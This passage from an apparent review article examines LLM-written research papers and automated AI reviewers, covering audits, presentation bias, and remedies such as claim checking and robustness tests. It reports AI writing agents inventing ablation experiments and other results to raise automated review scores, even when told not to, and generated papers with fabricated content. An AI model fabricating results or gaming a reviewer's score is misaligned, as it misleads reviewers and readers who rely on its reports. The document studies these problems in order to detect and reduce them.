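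Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model could detect such problems. They built 200 cases for each of four types of flaw, half of them clean, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for the 2026 journal version of the audit. The test's design explains some of the difficulty, because Luo and colleagues planted the leakage by editing code and logs, apparently without changing the papers, though real leakage can be just as hard to see from a paper.

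Optimizing for an automated reviewer's score can make this worse. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that extends existing papers and revises its drafts in response to automated reviews. When a review called for more ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, the writing agent often invented them, and the score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results was not enough to stop this. Giving it detailed, well-organized records of the real experiments helped more, but some invented experiments remained, typically in secondary analyses, which people are less likely to check.

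The developers chose a draft that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring drafts contained more false numbers and claims. This was only one set of drafts, judged by people who knew the project well, so it can't show how often higher-scoring drafts contain more made-up content. *BadScientist*, an October 2025 study, found more generally that fabricated papers could win high acceptance rates from automated reviewers.

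Other audits found similar problems in larger collections. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) describes a 2025 conference that required AI systems to be the main authors. A program looked up every reference in 253 submissions. Only about 44% of the papers had a match for every reference, though the search may have missed some real ones. Human co-authors also reported that models presented weak findings as significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one submission "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated", while the human reviewer thought that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or picked out the positive results.

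Some flaws are easy to see. *MLReplicate* (2026) found fabricated or unsupported experimental content from all four systems that reached its human evaluation. One system had also left placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" in its experimental section, which any competent reviewer should catch.

Reviewers do give flawed papers lower ratings when they can check the work behind the manuscript. The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers had to check claims against the code, logs and raw output, and they reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (28%). They reported these problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0, the lowest rating, and in 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. Many of the flawed papers would presumably have scored higher with a reviewer who saw only the text.

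These audits are good evidence that generated papers can contain serious flaws that the manuscript doesn't reveal, but weaker evidence that they contain more of these flaws than human papers do. People also report their best result and leave out the others, and none of these studies ran the same audit on human research. Most of the systems used models that are much less capable than the best current ones, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes or write papers in which the mistakes are harder to detect.

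### Cheap drafts multiply a small bias

FARS wrote its 166 papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. If a reviewer's bias raised the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, an author who submits two papers a year would gain one extra acceptance in ten years, while a system that submits 166 papers would gain about eight in under three weeks. This calculation assumes the bias exists and shows only that volume increases its effect. A high volume of papers could also make reviewing worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* presents a mathematical model of authors and reviewers in which easily produced papers can increase reviewers' workload. That makes superficial review more attractive, which rewards producing more such papers. The model uses illustrative numbers and doesn't predict the behavior of real conferences.

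### Signs that generated papers have no special advantage

Some automated reviewers seem to penalise machine writing. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, usually rated papers lower after a machine rewrite. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also found that the apparent bias towards machine-assisted papers at real conferences mostly disappeared when it compared papers of similar quality.

Fully generated papers have often scored badly too. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* used DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers, to rate published examples from five earlier research systems. Their average ratings ranged from 2.75 to 4.50 out of 10, and the lowest-rated system, The AI Scientist v2, also had the lowest presentation score, 1.5 out of 4. Three selected papers from the newer system, Jr. AI Scientist, averaged 5.75. Generated papers are therefore not always polished, at least by DeepReviewer's standards,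 and only systems that write well can benefit from polish.

The results from Agents4Science depend heavily on the reviewer. On a six-point scale, the submissions averaged 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Papers whose authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23% of submissions but only 15% of acceptances. Human experts also reviewed the 79 highest-scoring papers, so the lower acceptance rate may partly reflect their judgment. But Bianchi and colleagues chose those 79 using only the automated scores. Publishing the share of the 79 that met the 95% threshold would show whether the automated scores already favoured work with more human involvement.

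## What reduces the effect of presentation?

A program can delete a paper's author line, but tone and framing are much harder to remove because they run through every sentence. Proposed remedies give the reviewer new instructions, average or correct its scores, or change what it reads. Of these, researchers have tested only new instructions directly on reworded papers, and stricter instructions did not help.

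### Stricter instructions

The strict prompt in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points compared with the standard prompt, from 6.30 to 4.93. But framing affected ratings at least as much under the strict prompt as under the standard one. The table shows how many points higher the positively framed version of a paper scored than the negatively framed version.

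| Dimension | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that strictness does not consistently change sensitivity to framing, noting that the average effect of a rewrite was close to zero under both prompts (+0.003 and +0.020). But that average combines rewrites that raise scores with rewrites that lower them, so it could be near zero even for a very sensitive reviewer. The gaps in the table are a better measure of sensitivity, and the gap for evidence framing grew by more than half. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts this growth at about three standard errors, so it is probably not chance. Perhaps a model that has to find concrete evidence gives more weight to sentences that point it out.

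Strictness and robustness are different properties. A strict reviewer gives low scores, and a robust one gives the same score when only the presentation changes. If strictness takes a fixed amount *h* off every score, it cancels out of the comparison between two versions of a paper:

(*s(c, p′)* − *h*) − (*s(c, p)* − *h*) = *s(c, p′)* − *s(c, p)*

The explicit instruction to ignore presentation had less effect than it could have had. The model can only ignore presentation that it recognises, and it may mistake a paragraph that praises the results for evidence.

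Strict prompts still help against inflated ratings. With one, GPT-5.5's average rating of the original papers went from 0.60 points above the human average to 0.14 below it, and its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.62. But lower scores can also move papers closer to the acceptance threshold. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average for the originals fell from 7.7 to 6.5, just above the weak-accept mark of 6. Under the strict prompt, Opus 4.8's combined rewrites raised Gemini's share of weak accepts by 8 percentage points, compared with 2 under the standard prompt. Part of the difference came from the rewrites raising Gemini's ratings more under the strict prompt.

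### Instructions to check the paper

An instruction to compare particular passages changes the model's task rather than making its standard harsher. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi told the models to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, and descriptions of figures against the images. This cross-checking instruction raised detection of planted errors from 12.1% to 22.2%.

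Many of the planted errors were contradictions of these kinds, so the instruction might help less with other errors. Alharbi also used it only on papers with planted errors, so its false-alarm rate on sound papers is unknown. A reviewer that catches a wrong number can still give a paper a lower score for hedging with words like "may".

Longer instructions can have a much larger effect. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or detailed instructions on what to check, keeping the model and tools the same. With the detailed instructions, detection rose from 29% to 61% in astrophysics papers and from 34% to 73% in machine learning papers. The agent also wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts to check the astrophysics papers when it had detailed instructions, compared with none when it had the short request.

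Neither agent retrieved a cited paper, although both could have. In astrophysics, the agent with detailed instructions found 27% of the citation errors, while Skepthical found 47% with compulsory retrieval. Compulsory retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models had apparently learned the literature better. If a check matters, it seems safer to have a program force it than to make it optional for the model.

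The instructions don't have to be long. A concise version raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics to 69%, compared with 61% for the full 978-line version, though the concise one did slightly worse in machine learning.

The full instructions had a mixed effect on false alarms. In astrophysics, they lowered the share of GPT-5.5's objections that were clearly false from 8.7% to 3.4%. In machine learning, the number of clearly false objections fell from 12 to 9, but their share rose from 9% to 13% because the total fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69.

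None of these experiments measured whether checking makes a reviewer less sensitive to tone or framing. It might, since a model that has compared a claim with the table can rely less on the prose. But the reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study also had the tables, and they still gave hedged papers lower scores for evidence.

### Averaging over several rewrites

Another option is to have a program reword each paper several times and average the scores. Write the score of version *j* as

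*yⱼ* = *m* + *d* + *uⱼ* + *eⱼ*

Here *m* is the score the research would get without any effect of presentation, *d* is a shift that all the versions share, *uⱼ* is the effect of the particular wording of version *j*, and *eⱼ* is the noise in one review. The average over *k* versions is

*ȳ* = *m* + *d* + (1/*k*) Σ (*uⱼ* + *eⱼ*)

If the wording effects and the noise are independent, with standard deviations *σᵤ* and *σₑ*, the random part of the average of *k* versions has a standard deviation of √((*σᵤ²* + *σₑ²*)/*k*). Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured a noise standard deviation of 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the wording effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, the random part would have a standard deviation of 0.57 for one version and 0.19 for the average of nine.

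Averaging over rewritten versions leaves the shared part *d* in place, as averaging over a panel of reviewers does. If the authors hedged heavily and the rewriter kept their hedges, all nine versions might lose 0.4 points. The average would then be more precise than a single score, but still 0.4 points too low.

A rewriter that replaces the authors' tone with its own would remove the penalty for hedging. Every paper would then get roughly the same *d*, which would not change the ranking of papers, although a fixed acceptance threshold might need adjusting. A single rewrite would also provide this benefit, because it comes from putting all papers in one style.

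Averaging reduces the advantage of authors who try many drafts and submit the one with the luckiest wording, but it could be expensive. Baumann and colleagues paid about 25 cents per rewrite, while the more elaborate rewrites by Li and colleagues cost about $5 each. At those prices, nine rewrites would cost between about $2 and $45 per paper.

### Correcting for length with a regression

Statistical correction has a good record with chatbots. Dubois and colleagues developed their length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. They predict the judge's choice with a logistic regression. The probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on question *x* is

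logistic( (*θₘ* − *θ_b*) + *φ* · tanh(Δ*L* / *s*) + (*ψₘ* − *ψ_b*) · *γₓ* )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The *θ* terms stand for the general quality of the two models. Δ*L* is the difference in length between their answers, *s* is the typical size of such differences, and the tanh function stops a very long answer from counting for much more than a long one. The last term accounts for questions that suit one model better. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all questions to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

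Suppose that for one question the quality term is 0.1, the length term is 0.6 and the last term is zero. The predicted chance of winning is 67%, and removing the length term lowers it to 52%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or verbose answers and comparing them with its ordinary ones. The win rate was 23% for concise answers and 64% for verbose ones before the correction, and 42% and 52% after it.

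The method doesn't transfer directly to papers. A chatbot answers hundreds of questions at different lengths, so the regression can separate the effect of length from the quality of the model. A paper has one length and one level of quality, and a single rating can't separate their effects. Human ratings could stand in for quality, but the prose may have influenced those too.

A conference could instead estimate the effect from an experiment and subtract it from every paper's score. In the tone experiment, for example, the cautious versions had about 13 more hedges per thousand words than the confident ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.41 points lower. That is roughly 0.03 points for each additional hedge per thousand words. If the average paper had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, a paper with 10 would have about 0.27 points added to its score.

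This assumes that each extra hedge lowers the score by the same amount, and that none of the 0.41 points comes from the confident versions' extra boosters. It also requires a presentation feature that a program can easily count, such as hedges or words. There is no simple count for how strongly a paper plays up its evidence.

The correction also has to match the reviewer. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of chat answers in which one was an expanded version of the other. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. A length correction fitted to Llama would therefore make Claude's judgments worse. Authors could also exploit errors in the correction. If a hedge lowers a particular paper's score by 0.01 points and the correction adds 0.03, putting in more hedges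 raises the score.

Soumik also compared nine ways of reducing bias in chat judges. One of the best methods combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a second reading with the answers in the opposite order. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for the other models. However, better overall agreement doesn't necessarily mean less sensitivity to style, and reversing the order can't help a reviewer that reads one paper at a time.

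Training may offer a more lasting correction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes training judges on examples with irrelevant cues added, so that they learn to separate those cues from quality. The paired rewrites from the tone and framing experiments could supply such examples for paper reviewers. The training data would also need papers with planted flaws, because otherwise the model could learn to score both versions equally by giving every paper the same score.

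### Checking each claim before scoring

A claim checker tests a paper's statements one at a time, before anything gives the paper a score:

1. List each claim the authors make, along with the passage that contains it.
2. Find the table, figure, proof or analysis that is supposed to support it.
3. Judge whether that evidence supports the claim as worded.
4. Calculate a soundness score from these judgments.

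*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out the first three steps and leaves the decision to a human reviewer. Separate agents compare claims with earlier literature, redo derivations, inspect the code and examine the experimental design. Another agent runs the code where possible. The system then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

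One of their test papers presents a system that generates 3D city scenes from text. The paper claims that one component, Urban MLLM, contributes most to quality, but the table it offers as evidence, which shows the effect of removing each component, contradicts this. The table measures quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Removing Urban MLLM raises FID by 4.49, while removing another component, texture enhancement, raises it by 15.38.

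The checker would compare 4.49 with 15.38 whether the authors wrote that Urban MLLM "clearly" contributes most or "appears to". This is the main reason to expect claim checking to reduce the effect of tone.

By running the code, FactReview found a problem that was not visible in the manuscript. It ran the system on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and both runs passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures. FactReview therefore marked the claim that text controls the output as "questioned", while a single call to GPT-5.5 had marked it as "supported".

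Yue and colleagues report that, across 300 papers, FactReview gave 79.2% of claims the same status as human annotators did. It marked 6.8% of the flawed or questioned claims as supported, compared with 29.6% for a single model call and 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex agent with the same instructions. The comparison may have favoured FactReview because the annotators started from a list of claims that its software had extracted, though they corrected the list. Running the code produced valid evidence for at least one claim in only 8 of the 28 papers that had code.

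The table shows these results beside those of Zubeldia and colleagues. The false-alarm figures measure different things, so they can be compared only within each study.

| System | Papers | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | 300, mixed | 76% | Fails to confirm 22% of sound claims |
| Single call to GPT-5.5 | 300, mixed | 44% | Fails to confirm 23% of sound claims |
| Skepthical | 15, astrophysics | 71% | 2.8% of objections clearly false |
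| Skepthical | 15, machine learning | 77% | 4.0% of objections clearly false |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 15, astrophysics | 61% | 3.4% of objections clearly false |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 15, machine learning | 81% | 13% of objections clearly false |

The 22% figure overstates how often FactReview raised a false objection, because some of the sound claims it failed to confirm were only unverified. Earlier tools seem to have been worse. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% in a 2025 report on error-detection tools.

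FactReview's last step may do the most to reduce the effect of presentation. A language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and then a program assigns the claim's status by fixed rules. In the standard setting, at least two thirds of the checks that apply to a claim must find sufficient support. When Yue and colleagues let the model apply the same rules to the same evidence, the share of flawed or questioned claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Fixed rules leave a model less room to notice a flaw and then excuse it, as the models that judged experiment plans often did.

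Claim checking would still leave some effects of framing. It can credit only the claims that a paper states, so a paper that reports its best results only in a table, without comment, gives the checker less to confirm. It also can't determine how important a finding is. If the reviewer that sets the final score reads the original prose as well as the checker's report, the prose can still influence the score.

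### Restating every paper in one style

In normalization, a model extracts a paper's claims, methods and results and restates them in one fixed style, and the reviewer reads only the restatement. The prompts that Dycke and Gurevych used to extract a paper's findings, conclusions and results could serve as a template. Their output also lists the paragraphs each item came from, so a person can trace it back.

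Take the invented sentence about a method with 71.2% accuracy. The clumsy, polished, padded and confident versions could all produce the same record:

- **Claim:** the method is more accurate than the baseline.
- **Result:** 71.2% against 69.8% on the test set, mean of three runs.
- **Variation between runs:** not reported.

As the last line shows, a form with fixed fields also exposes missing information, which reviewers find hard to notice in ordinary prose. Listing every result in the same way should reduce the effect of evidence framing. Clarity needs a separate score based on the original paper, because the restatement hides how well the authors wrote.

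*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar method to peer reviews, rewriting comments in two rounds to hide whether a person or a model wrote them. The first round removes features such as emphatic adjectives and hedges. The second reduces each sentence to a plain statement of 12 to 18 words, so "The authors should add ablations" becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper."

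*ECHO* (2026) measured how much style such rewriting removes, using an attack that links anonymous reviews to submissions by their style and content. When a model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information the attack got from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. This suggests that rewriting can remove more than half of the style signal and keep most of the content. But a review is much shorter than a paper, and the features that identify a writer may not be the ones that sway a reviewer.

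The biggest risk of rewriting a paper is removing hedges that carry meaning. A rule against hedges would change "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y", making a careful author appear to overclaim. A better rule would record the degree of certainty in a separate field, but the rewriter would then have to decide which hedges express real uncertainty and which are habit.

Rewriters also lose information and introduce errors. FactReview's extraction missed 12% of the claims in a sample of papers, though human participants missed 32%. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that language models rewriting personal stories used fewer causal connectives, such as "because", and more abstract language, even when the prompt only asked for a rewrite. If the same happens to papers, normalization could remove the reasoning that a reviewer needs to check. Earlier experiments found that models often state results more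 broadly than the source does, which would hurt cautious authors most if it happened in normalized papers.

Normalizing a paper's style does not remove overclaims, because they are part of its content. "Our method clearly beats all existing models" becomes "The method outperforms all existing models", which is just as false if the authors tested only three. Assertive claims of novelty would also remain. Normalization therefore works best with claim checking, which can compare the plain statement with the evidence.

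No published experiment seems to have tested either remedy on papers that differ only in presentation. Researchers could easily do so by applying normalization or claim checking to the rewritten papers from the tone and framing experiments before review. If the remedy works, the score gap between the confident and cautious versions should shrink, while planted flaws should lower scores at least as much as before.

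### A test to run before deployment

The 2026 conference experiments measure the quality of reviews, not whether rewording a paper changes its score, so they do not show what reduces the effect of presentation. Baumann and colleagues report that area chairs at NeurIPS judge reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had a model's help, and that EMNLP, a language processing conference, asks authors whether machine reviews are accurate and relevant.

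Baumann and colleagues propose that venues test automated reviewers for resistance to manipulation, check their accuracy and false-positive rates, and publish their prompts and model versions. A venue could put this into practice as follows:

1. **Fix the whole system.** This includes the model version, the prompt, the tools and any normalization step.
2. **Choose about 200 papers** that are newer than the model's training data and cover a wide range of fields and human ratings.
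3. **Make seven altered versions of each paper.** These are a confident one, a cautious one, one that plays up the evidence, one that plays it down, one with harmless edits, one with a serious flaw, and one with the same flaw in confident prose. People should check a sample of the rewrites for changed claims.
4. **Review every version separately,** and review the originals twice.
5. **Compare the scores** with pass marks that the venue set before seeing any results.

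The pass marks below are only examples.

| Comparison | What it measures | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of the same original | Noise | None |
| Confident minus cautious, and evidence played up minus played down | Effect of presentation | 95% confidence interval within ±0.2 points |
| Harmless edits minus serious flaw | Response to bad research | 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.5 points |
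| Sound but cautious against flawed but confident | Which matters more when they conflict | Sound version scores higher for at least three quarters of papers |
| Objections to the originals | False alarms | Under 5% clearly false |

With a reviewer as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 papers give a margin of error of about ±0.1 points (1.96 × 0.69 / √200). A reviewer that ignores tone would nearly always meet the ±0.2 limit, and one that takes off 0.4 points for hedging would nearly always fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash is noisier, so it would need six or seven reviews of each version to reach the same precision.

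At the prices Li and colleagues paid, about $5 per rewrite and 20 cents per review, the test's five full rewrites and nine reviews of each paper would cost about $5,400 in total. The small edits would add little to that. The time people spend checking the rewrites would probably cost more than the model calls.

Passing once is not enough, because authors will adapt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, warn that fixed tests can overstate a reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and respond to its scores. The venue should therefore give a test team the same access that authors would have and let it revise the wording of each paper 20 times. The reviewer should then score the chosen draft again several times, because luck may have raised the score that got it chosen. The venue should also repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model or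 the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 responded to heavy qualification in opposite directions, so a pass with one model is weak evidence that the next will pass.
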